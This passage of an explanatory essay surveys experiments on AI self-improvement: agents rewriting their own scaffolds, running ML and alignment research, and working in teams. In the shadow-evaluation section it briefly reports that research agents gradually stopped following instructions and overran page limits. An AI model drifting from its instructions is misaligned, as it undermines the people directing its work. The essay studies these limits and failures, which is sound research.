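Each round applies the current improver to itself, with û as the scoring function: I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L). The model, the tasks and the scoring stay fixed.

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that depends on whether certain hidden positions contain an odd or even number of ones, and some labels are wrong. The solution is a program that predicts the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, accuracy averaged over five runs started at about 61% and rose over the first few rounds. GPT-4 wrote improvers that kept several good candidates at once, or that explored widely at first and more cautiously later. Zelikman and colleagues then applied one improved improver to five other tasks without changing it further. It beat the original on all five. The largest gap was 75.1% to 21.2%, on a logic problem, and the smallest was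 22.1% to 20.6%, on a scheduling-like assignment problem.

The same procedure lowered average performance with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed strategies, such as replacing random pieces of text, that did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver's own code.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let the agent edit its entire codebase, including its tools, instructions and helper agents. At each step, the highest-scoring agent so far studied the earlier results, chose an improvement and made it. Half of the score came from benchmark results, a quarter from cost and a quarter from running time. The weights, the selection rule and the time limit stayed fixed.

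Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, the agent's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a high of 53%. It swung from 44% at iteration 12 to 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14. With only 50 tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 7 points, so picking the highest one slightly overstates the gain. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, rose only from 65% to 71%.

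The starting score was also artificially low because the agent had only five minutes per task. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early gain to faster file editing, which helped it finish in time. In a separate run on competition maths and graduate-level science questions, the agent barely improved. It often just passed the question to o3-mini, which already did well on such questions on its own, and the researchers suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted o3-mini's reasoning. They conclude that scaffold changes help most on long tasks that need tools and several steps. They did not report whether the improved agent worked with other models.

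Robeyns and colleagues also noticed that the agent's first ideas shaped its later ones. A run that began with a poor idea, such as an elaborate way of storing open files, tended to produce variations on it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive helps because it lets the search return to an older agent. The reduced version that imitates Robeyns and colleagues' rule by always using the best agent as the parent finished about 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench.

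### Choosing and changing the improver

An agent's own score may be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. Suppose one agent scores 50 but none of its descendants exceeds 52, while another scores 40 but has descendants that reach 60. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule at first favours the agent with 50. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) instead rates an agent by its descendants' results. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine's name refers to the biological idea of a clade, which is an ancestor and all its descendants, and its measure of a clade's promise is called metaproductivity. As before, the agents' code can be edited and the model is frozen.

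*Hyperagents* goes further and makes the improvement procedure editable. The instructions for improving agents belong to the same program as the code for solving tasks, so an agent can rewrite both. This matters most for tasks other than coding. Getting better at coding may also make an agent better at editing agents, but there is no reason to expect the same from getting better at marking essays, for example. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this design with gains that transfer between domains, which would be hard to explain if the agents had only learned tricks for one benchmark. The search still relies on task results to choose which versions to develop further.

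### Improvement without benchmark scores

Running every new agent on dozens of tasks is the expensive part of these searches, and it may also fit the agents to the quirks of one benchmark. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, built a system called ELITE that searches without a benchmark. A model reads the current agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, proposes seven improvements, and implements each one in a separate copy of the agent. A program discards any copy that doesn't run properly. The model then compares the code of the remaining copies, looks for changes that work well together, and writes a new agent that combines them. The new agent replaces the current one if it passes some basic checks.

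The agent can edit its scaffold, but the weights, the procedure and the checks stay fixed. Within the loop, the model selects which changes to keep and the program checks whether the result works, but nobody measures whether a child agent solves more tasks until the search is over.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, giving all three the same starting agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two older systems guided their searches with results from 60 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer software problems. The final test used the same 60 tasks plus samples from two benchmarks that none of the searches had used. The scores are average percentages over three runs.

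| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 | $8 |

The older systems did slightly better than ELITE on the tasks that guided their searches. On the other two benchmarks, they gained almost nothing, while ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 points. This suggests that the older systems partly adapted to their 60 tasks. However, ELITE's gain was also far larger on SWE-bench Pro than elsewhere, although it used no results from those tasks. A better scaffold probably helps more on SWE-bench Pro, so a large gain there is not by itself a sign of overfitting.

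The contrast was weaker with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8 on Polyglot, while ELITE gained 8.7 and 11.3, though each older system had only one run. ELITE's scaffolds also carried over between models. When run with Qwen, the scaffold ELITE had evolved with DeepSeek did better on all three benchmarks than those the older systems had evolved with DeepSeek.

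Without the checks, ELITE's scores fell below the starting agent's on every benchmark. In another variant, Ren and colleagues tested the seven children on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best child instead of combining changes. That agent reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but 62.0% on Polyglot, 2 points below the starting agent. This was a single run, but it fits the suspicion that selecting on a benchmark produces agents suited to that benchmark.

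Most of these experiments began with a weak scaffold, so part of the gain may have come from catching up with what human developers already knew. Ren and colleagues therefore also tried mini-swe-agent, an established open-source agent, running the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. After ten rounds, its score had risen from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, from 70% to 78% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot. The gain on SWE-bench Pro, seven more tasks out of 60, is smaller than the gains from weak starting points, but it shows that an agent with a recent model and a decent scaffold could still find improvements.

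### The frozen-model ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare such an agent to a craftsman whose hands stay the same while his workshop improves. Better tools extend what he can make, but no arrangement of the workshop makes his hands more dexterous. They turn this into an argument about a system with frozen weights W and an editable scaffold C, which rests on two assumptions:

- Rewriting C can widen the set of edits the agent can reach, even though W stays the same.
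- The weights set a maximum quality, V*(W), which the agent cannot exceed with any scaffold it is able to build.

The conclusion follows from the bounded-score theorem, with V*(W) replacing the maximum score. However often the agent rewrites its tools, it cannot score above V*(W) unless someone changes the model. Freezing the weights therefore eventually limits improvement, but progress before then may be fast or uneven.

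To illustrate the first assumption, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and keeps it for later rounds, so it can check fixes that it couldn't check before. This is plausible, but the rising scores of real agents don't prove it. The best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine made several attempts at a task and chose among them. That can raise the share of problems solved on the first submission even if the model could already solve all of those problems some of the time. The agent that Robeyns and colleagues built benefited from faster file editing, which lets an agent finish tasks within the time limit that it might have finished anyway with more time.

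The second assumption is harder to test. Scores cannot exceed 1, so there is always some maximum. The assumption is informative only if that maximum, V*(W), is well below 1, and nobody knows how to calculate it. V*(W) also depends on what counts as a scaffold and how much computing is allowed. Zhang and colleagues point out that Python can express any computation. An agent could in principle write a program that solves a task without calling the model, or one that trains a new model, in which case the weights are no longer frozen. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that a stronger scaffold and a larger computing budget might partly make up for a weaker model.

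There is good evidence that the model affects how far these agents get. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench scored 33.0% with o3-mini, 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite an experiment by Xue and Yang (2026), who let a model design its own improvement process as it worked. This did better than more rigid methods with a strong model and worse with a medium-strength one. These results fit the second assumption, but they show only that models differed in how far they got with the scaffolds tried so far, and a better scaffold might still improve any model's results.

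Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment aimed at the first assumption. They would give a fixed model new abilities in stages and measure the gain per round and pass@k at each stage. Pass@k should stay about the same for large k if a new tool only makes the agent faster or more consistent, but should rise if the tool lets the agent solve new problems.

Under the two assumptions, only an agent that writes and keeps its own tools could show a plateau that rises during a run. If pass@k stayed flat from one stage to the next, that would be evidence against the first assumption, at least for those tools. The experiment could not confirm the second assumption, because a finite number of attempts with a few scaffolds cannot rule out a better, untried scaffold.

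### Better at improving, or only at coding

A loop that raises coding scores is recursive only if the later agents are also better at producing their successors. Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that code better will also produce better successors, because editing an agent is a coding task. Zelikman and colleagues, however, note that an improver that does better on ordinary tasks need not be better at improving itself.

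The most relevant evidence comes from comparing the full Darwin Gödel Machine, in which evolved agents made the edits, with a version in which the starting agent made every edit. In the full system, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the other version, and the best score was 11 points higher. The evolved agents seem to have been better at editing agents. But the share was also 32.5% in a third version, which had no archive but did let agents edit themselves, so the share depends on which parents the system chooses as well as on who edits them.

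The improvement may also have been narrow. In every version, o1 decided what to change, and the agent only carried out the request. A better file editor would help an agent make the changes without giving it better ideas. Choosing what to change is closer to an AI researcher's work, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did not test whether its agents got better at it.

The pace of improvement gives little sign of recursion either. In one ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, the first accepted update raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four updates added a net 5 points, and two of them lowered the score. Later agents had less room to improve, so they may have been better at improving agents even though their gains were smaller, but this is not the pattern expected from a strongly recursive process.

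A direct test would have the starting agent and several of its descendants, say from generations 20, 40 and 80, each try to improve the same ten parent agents, with the same model, budget and number of attempts. Each of these editors would choose its own changes. Researchers would then test the resulting child agents on problems not used in the search. An editor's own score on those problems would measure its coding ability, and the average gain of its children over their parents would measure its skill at improving agents.

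Suppose the generation-80 agent solves 50% of the problems and the starting agent 20%, but the children of both gain an average of 2 points. The later agent is then better at coding but no better at improving agents. If its children gain 5 points, it is better at both. To test whether these are separate skills, the researchers could add human-designed agents with the same coding scores but different histories, and include parents whose task is not coding. If editors with equal coding scores produced equally good children, a coding benchmark would be a reasonable measure of both skills, as Zhang and colleagues assume. The researchers could then use the children as editors in a second round to see whether skill at improving agents passes from one generation to the next.

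## Whether AI engineers and researchers can build a better model

A better scaffold cannot raise a limit set by the model's weights, so premise 2 also requires agents to produce a better model. People trained every model used in the scaffold experiments. Building a model involves several kinds of work, and agents are far better at some than others.

### The steps of model development

Suppose a laboratory wants to improve the model inside the coding agent that stalled at 43 problems out of 100. The work has roughly six steps:

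1. Choose a direction. The researchers suspect that the model loses track of large programs, and decide to look for training data that would help.
2. Design an experiment. They plan to train two small models that differ only in how many long programs they see.
3. Write the code that prepares the data, trains the models and tests them.
4. Run the experiment, which includes reserving chips, starting the jobs and fixing crashes.
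5. Interpret the results. If one model scores 2 points higher, they have to work out whether the long programs helped or the difference is chance.
6. Decide what enters the large training run. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the large run costs too much to repeat.

In most published experiments, people do step 1 in advance and agents do steps 2 to 5. Nearly all the experiments concern post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When agents have worked on pretraining, the models have been very small.

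### Writing and running the code

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times faster.

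The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so it does not mean that real training runs could become 52 times faster. Anthropic considers comparisons between models, and with a person doing the same task, more informative than the number. The goal is also fixed in advance. A faster program leaves more computing power for other experiments, but it does not make the trained model more capable.

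Agents can also turn most ideas written in ordinary language into working experiments. Zitong Yang's thesis, *Continually self-improving AI*, describes a system that does this for hundreds of ideas at a time. For each idea, a model writes ten versions of the code change and gets up to two chances to correct any version that does not fit the existing code. The system sends the first version that fits to a cluster of chips and collects the result. When two Claude 4.5 models implemented their own ideas for pretraining, about 90% or more of the experiments produced a valid result. On a post-training task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas produced a valid result when Sonnet implemented them, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them.

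### Searching for a better training method

When the goal is to raise a number, agents can design experiments as well as run them. Self-Developing, an early system that Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2024) described in *Can Large Language Models Invent Algorithms to Improve Themselves?*, had a model with 7 billion weights write programs for merging models. Merging combines the weights of several related models without further training. Each program, a, took the differences between the weights of three specialised models (C₁, C₂ and C₃) and those of the original model, M₀, and combined them into a single change:

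M = M₀ + a(C₁ − M₀, C₂ − M₀, C₃ − M₀)

The model wrote 3,000 programs in each of three rounds, of which usually 100 to 300 ran. The researchers scored the merged models, then used the best 3% and worst 10% of the programs to train the model that wrote them to write more like the best ones.

The original model solved 70.1% of GSM8K problems. The best merged models solved 75.8% after the first round, 76.0% after the second and 76.1% after the third, compared with 71.9% for the best human-designed merging method. Almost all of the gain came in the first round, before the program writer had received any training. Training seemed to help more on MATH, a harder set, where the scores rose from 7.0% to 7.5% and then 8.5%, but a human-designed method also reached 8.5%. The comparison somewhat favours the AI system, which tried hundreds of working programs while the main human methods tried 27 combinations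 of settings. Every program started from the original model rather than from the previous round's improved model.

The first of two more recent results in Yang's thesis concerns the supply of data. Yang and his co-authors found pairs of similar documents in a fixed collection, trained a model to write one document of a pair from the other, and used it to generate new text for pretraining. For a model with 3 billion weights, the generated text gave about 43% of the gain in question-answering accuracy that 20 times as much unique text would have given, and for a model with 6 billion weights, it gave 58%. No stronger model wrote the text, although a separate small model matched the documents. This procedure can therefore ease a limit on data without new data from outside, but people invented it.

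In the second result, AI agents looked for the training methods. Yang, Chenglei Si and others also published this work as *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026). A model proposed a batch of ideas, the automated system tested them, and the model used the results to propose the next batch, for up to ten rounds. One task was to improve the reinforcement learning of a maths model with 1.5 billion weights. The other was to pretrain a model with 124 million weights to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible.

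| | Post-training: accuracy on MATH | Pretraining: minutes to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 48.0% | 35.9 |
| Best result of the AI search | 69.4% | 19.7 |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 |

The AI search roughly matched the best human result in post-training but fell far short of it in pretraining, where the human result came from a public competition. The pretraining search was also indirect, because it looked for the most accurate model after 25 minutes of training, and the researchers measured the time to the target only for the best solution. Ten rounds of 80 ideas would take about 330 hours on an eight-chip machine if every idea used its full 25 minutes.

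The results of earlier experiments helped the model choose later ones. When GPT-5 proposed the ideas, the search did about as well as plain repeated sampling in the first round and clearly better in later rounds. However, only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving steadily, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet levelled off early. The researchers also tried to train a model to propose better ideas by rewarding it for successful experiments. This improved its average idea but not its best ideas, which research mostly depends on.

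PostTrainBench gives agents a small pretrained model, a target benchmark and a fixed amount of time. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes a run in which an agent trained Gemma-3-4B to answer GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The first version of the model scored zero on a sample of 20 questions because it had learned to copy the instructions. The agent found the fault and changed the format of the training data, and the model then scored 30.1%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Guessing would score about 25% because each question has four possible answers, so the agent had fixed the training process but taught the model little science.

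Later agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that its agent scored higher than every earlier autonomous agent on all four of the small models it tested. On one of them, its overall score was 35.66, against 31.91 for the best earlier agent. On coding problems, its version of Qwen3-1.7B came close to the 68.9% scored by the version that the model's developers had post-trained.

### A larger model and a misleading score

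Experiments on small models take little enough compute that researchers can repeat them and easily tell a real gain from a lucky run. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) used a model with 30 billion weights, so each repetition required a full training run and a lot of compute. They entered a public NVIDIA competition in which participants post-trained the same model to solve logic puzzles.

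People first prepared working training and test code. In each of four rounds, eight agents each received a copy. One repeated the standard training to measure random variation, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as changes to the data mix or the training schedule. Another agent summarised the results, and a "meta agent" rewrote the search plan for the next round. The campaign took several weeks on clusters of H200 chips, without human intervention between the preparation and the final entry.

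| Round | Internal test score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the agents' entry ranked eighth of about 4,000 on 1 June 2026.

Round 3 tested whether the agents could interpret results. They raised accuracy on equation puzzles, the weakest category on the internal test, from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. This raised the internal score sharply but hardly changed the leaderboard score. When they gave the category less weight in training, its internal score fell with no drop in the leaderboard score. The meta agent concluded that the internal score had become a poor guide, and in round 4 it asked for changes that might lower that score while raising the leaderboard score.

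Shi and colleagues consider this change of plan a discovery, and more important than the ranking. It is a good example of an agent interpreting evidence correctly, but people had already written permanent instructions telling the meta agent to treat the leaderboard score as decisive and to watch for gaps between the two scores. The agents still had to find the cause of the gap and decide what to do about it. Because the leaderboard guided the search, the final score may also slightly overstate the system's performance, and nobody has repeated the campaign. The same system has since completed post-training runs on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but there are no human results to compare them with.

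### Two unpublished research questions

All of these agents had a score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had none, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer because the paper was unpublished, and the reviewer had already spent months on the same question.

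One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was given before. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, web access, and the ability to start other agents. They could also get reviews of their drafts from another copy of the model and three outside AI reviewing tools.

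The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for a more readable draft. The agents did better than most of the researchers' collaborators had predicted. Nine out of eleven had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

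The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers.

| | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Both reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents then abandoned their most ambitious hypotheses after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

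Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs.
- When an experiment failed, they did not think of a better test or another way to frame the question.
- They made small corrections but never gave up an unpromising approach and started again.
- They managed their resources poorly, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.
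- They gradually stopped following instructions, so both papers exceeded the page limit.

More feedback would probably not have helped much. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it noticed many of the faults the human reviewers later criticised. But it listed them alongside minor points, and the agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims.

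The researchers repeated the tabular-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a real dataset, but it also failed to make a new contribution, and it used up its $3,000 in little more than two days. After early trial runs, the researchers had also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the agents had done in their research.

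Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. The agents had six days, compared with months for the original authors, and they had to submit something. Several of the researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. They have published the reviews and the records they could make public, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

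### The automated alignment researchers

Agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, were much more successful in an experiment reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The researchers chose ten alignment failures, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents tried to post-train a small model, with 2 to 7 billion weights, to misbehave less.

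The agents began with a survey of earlier research. They then proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could see one another's results. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or to train on the test questions. The score used three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, it measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had covered:

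closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed across the benchmarks. This mean is zero if any of the fractions is zero, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to succeed. Methods that significantly reduced general ability did not count.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every case.

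For comparison, the researchers asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the people were paid $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest. The people proposed ideas without testing them or seeing their scores, while the agents' result was somewhat exaggerated because it was the best of about 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without reducing general ability, so even a small gain would have put the agents ahead. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas.

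### From small experiments to a large model

A method that works in an experiment may not work on the model that a company wants to release, as an earlier Anthropic project shows. AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. According to Anthropic, two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases.

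Chen and colleagues had more success in a preliminary experiment with an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training on good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, which scores slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on a general index of ability, to improve it. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

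This is close to what premise 2 describes, because a current model improved a slightly more capable one. But Sonnet could only create training data, and the researchers chose the ten failures and the audit that measured them. The same audit guided the search and produced the final score. The training also changed the model's behavior rather than its capabilities, and making a model more honest does not necessarily make it a better engineer.

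### Known targets and open questions

The alignment researchers succeeded and the agents in the shadow evaluations failed, but both used Opus 4.8, so a difference between models cannot explain the different results. Chen and colleagues measured whether agents can find a method that raises a given score when they can make many attempts, while Kirgis and colleagues measured whether agents can decide what would count as an answer, gather convincing evidence for it and recognise when they have failed. A weak idea took up half an hour and got a low score in the first experiment, but could use up the whole project in the second.

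The human comparisons also differed. The people competing with the alignment researchers had a few hours and no experiments, which made them easier to beat. The NeurIPS papers took months of work, which made their standard hard to reach. A fairer comparison would let people revise their alignment methods using the same computing budget as the agents, and would give researchers new to the NeurIPS questions the same six days.

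An automated laboratory would face both kinds of work. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that research without a clear measure of success could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident in the result. In the shadow evaluations, experts who knew the questions well caught the errors. Without those experts, only AI reviewers would have checked the agents' work, and one of these reviewers recommended accepting early drafts.

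### The dispute over research direction

Some people think that choosing a research direction is a separate skill, and that AI is worse at it than at its other skills. The shadow evaluations support this view, and Anthropic agrees that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. It also accepts that more data and computing power might not give AI the judgement of a great researcher, in which case progress would need a new idea.

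Anthropic tried to measure this judgement using records of its researchers' work with Claude. It selected 129 moments when a researcher took an unhelpful detour, showed various models only what had happened up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and the later Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

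These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If these two sets represented all research decisions, a model that scored 64% and 20% would win half of the comparisons only if about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were poor. Models' judgement about next steps seems to be improving, but the test does not show that they have caught up with researchers. It also gives little evidence of how well models choose which problem to work on.

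Others think that large numbers of cheap experiments can replace good judgement. Anthropic points out that ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, finding what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic adds that AI's ability to choose good research directions may simply improve with time, as its ability to explain jokes did.

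Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five of a researcher's ideas works but only one in 50 of an agent's. If the researcher tests 10 ideas and the agent tests 500, the researcher finds 2 that work and the agent finds 10, despite its poor judgement. But if the test also wrongly approves 5% of the useless ideas, the agent ends up with about 25 false successes as well, while the researcher probably has none. The argument therefore depends on having an accurate test that takes little time and computing power. It is weaker where a single experiment takes weeks on a cluster of chips, because the supply of computing power limits the number of attempts.

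The most direct evidence for this view comes from Chen and colleagues, who started 30 searches from human ideas and let the agents choose the starting point for another 30. Both groups did about equally well. But the agents without a human idea had read the research literature, and they relied on it heavily. In their work on users' false beliefs, 98% of the methods were versions of one published approach. People had also already chosen the failures and the benchmarks. The experiment shows that the agents did not need an expert to suggest how to reach a target, but it did not test whether they could choose the target.

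The pretraining results in Yang's thesis suggest the opposite. After hundreds of experiments, with the results of each round guiding the next, the AI search's solution was still more than nine times slower than the best human solution. In the shadow evaluations, the agents that ran on Claude did not use the resources they had. Being able to run many experiments can make up for poor judgement only if the agent can detect that it should keep looking.

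### Improving people and AI together

Weston and Foerster propose co-improvement, in which AI agents would work with human researchers instead of alone. Developers would train AI systems specifically to collaborate at every stage of research, from choosing problems to running experiments, and would measure this skill much as they now measure skill at coding. The collaboration is meant to make people better researchers too. People would supply what AI systems still lack and stay involved in decisions about what to build.

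The failures in the shadow evaluations suggest that such help would matter most while a project is under way. An expert who looked at the persona project after five hours could have told the agent that its data were too narrow and that it had given up its other ideas too soon. Chen and colleagues found that human ideas did not help, but this is not strong evidence against expert advice during a project, because each search received one written idea at the start and no advice afterwards. They recommend that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people then refine those methods.

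Nobody has tested a mixed team in either of these settings. Researchers could do so by repeating a shadow evaluation with three groups: agents working alone, agents with an hour of expert advice each day, and people with ordinary tools. If the advice turned a rejected paper into a good one, a small amount of human judgement would be enough to keep model development going. Companies might still stop paying for that judgement, because an agent that costs $4 an hour can run all night, while the expert is available for only part of the day. They would be more tempted to go on without advice as the agents improved.

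## Whether a team of agents can go beyond its best member

Without an expert to advise it, an agent can get a second opinion only from other agents. Premise 3 is that a team of agents can do more than its best member. In the shadow evaluations, each agent could start helper agents and ask AI reviewers to criticise its drafts, but both papers still failed. Two papers are too few to show whether the premise is true, and teams can help in ways that those agents hardly used.

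### Four things a team can add

A team can make more attempts at a task than a single agent, which helps as long as something can pick out the best one. Its members can also vote on an answer, which needs no separate evaluator, or divide a task so that each does only part of it. They can also build up a shared stock of discoveries, such as better tools or training methods, so that one member's findings improve the others' later work.

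Attempts and votes are the easiest to analyse. Suppose three agents each solve 70% of tasks, and their failures are independent. All three solve 34.3% of the tasks and exactly two solve another 44.1%, so a majority vote is right on 78.4%. All three fail on 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%, so a perfect checker, which picks a right answer whenever there is one, solves 97.3%. If the agents fail on the same tasks, both figures stay at 70%. Other patterns of failure are possible too:

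| How the failures fall | Majority vote | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents fail on the same tasks | 70% | 70% |
| Failures are independent | 78.4% | 97.3% |
| No two agents fail on the same task | 100% | 100% |
| Every failure involves exactly two agents | 55% | 100% |

The members are equally good in every row, so their individual scores do not determine what the team can do. In the last row, the vote does worse than any member. Voting also works only when correct answers look alike, as in multiple-choice tests. Two correct bug fixes may use quite different code, so a team of coding agents usually needs tests or a judge instead. Real checkers make mistakes, and how much those mistakes matter is a question for premise 4.

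### What selection and voting can reach

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proved several results about teams of agents with frozen models. One concerns best-of-k selection, in which k members each produce an answer and the team keeps the best. Let V*(W, Cᵢ) be the quality of the best answer that member i could ever reach with weights W and scaffold Cᵢ. The team's ceiling is then

V*(team) = the largest of V*(W, C₁), V*(W, C₂), …, V*(W, Cₖ)

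The team always selects an answer that one of its members wrote, so it can't get a better answer than its best member could. The researchers had conjectured that selection could sometimes beat the best member, but found a counterexample when they checked the proof by computer.

Selection saves time. If the team works in rounds and keeps the best draft each time, its guaranteed gain in a round is the largest that any member can guarantee. For example, if the current draft scores 60 out of 100 and one member would add 2 points and another 5, the team gains 5. It still has only 40 points to gain in total, but it gains them sooner.

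This doesn't contradict the figure of 97.3%. In the theorem, the ceiling is the quality of the best answer that a member can reach, not the share of tasks it solves. An agent that can solve even one task perfectly has the highest possible ceiling. The theorem therefore allows a team to solve many more tasks than its best member, as long as each task could have been solved by some member. But reaching 97.3% may not require a team, because a single agent with a 70% chance of solving any given task can reach the same figure by trying each task three times.

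A majority vote is right on every task only if fewer than half the members fail each one. In a team of 30, at most 14 members can fail any one task. Developers can use this condition to test whether a team is varied enough for majority voting to work.

A team could also consult the same members repeatedly, giving more weight each time to the tasks it is still getting wrong, and combine all the answers in a weighted vote. Let ε₀ be the smallest share of tasks that any weighted vote of these members gets wrong. Let γ be the margin by which the member consulted in each round beats 50% on the reweighted tasks. If ε₀ is above zero, that margin can last for at most T rounds, where

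T ≤ ln(1/ε₀) ÷ 2γ²

With ε₀ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 115 rounds. More computing power does not extend it, but adding a new member might. The limit disappears if some weighted vote of the members gets every task right. Few coding agents currently keep every attempt and combine them, and they normally overwrite each draft.

### A test with 30 similar agents

To see whether real agents fail on different tasks, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues reanalyzed their bug-fixing experiment, treating the 30 runs on each task, half with Claude Sonnet and half with Claude Haiku, as a team of 30 agents. On at least one of the 55 tasks, all 30 agents failed. On 23 tasks, at least half of them failed, so a majority vote would have been wrong on 42% of the tasks.

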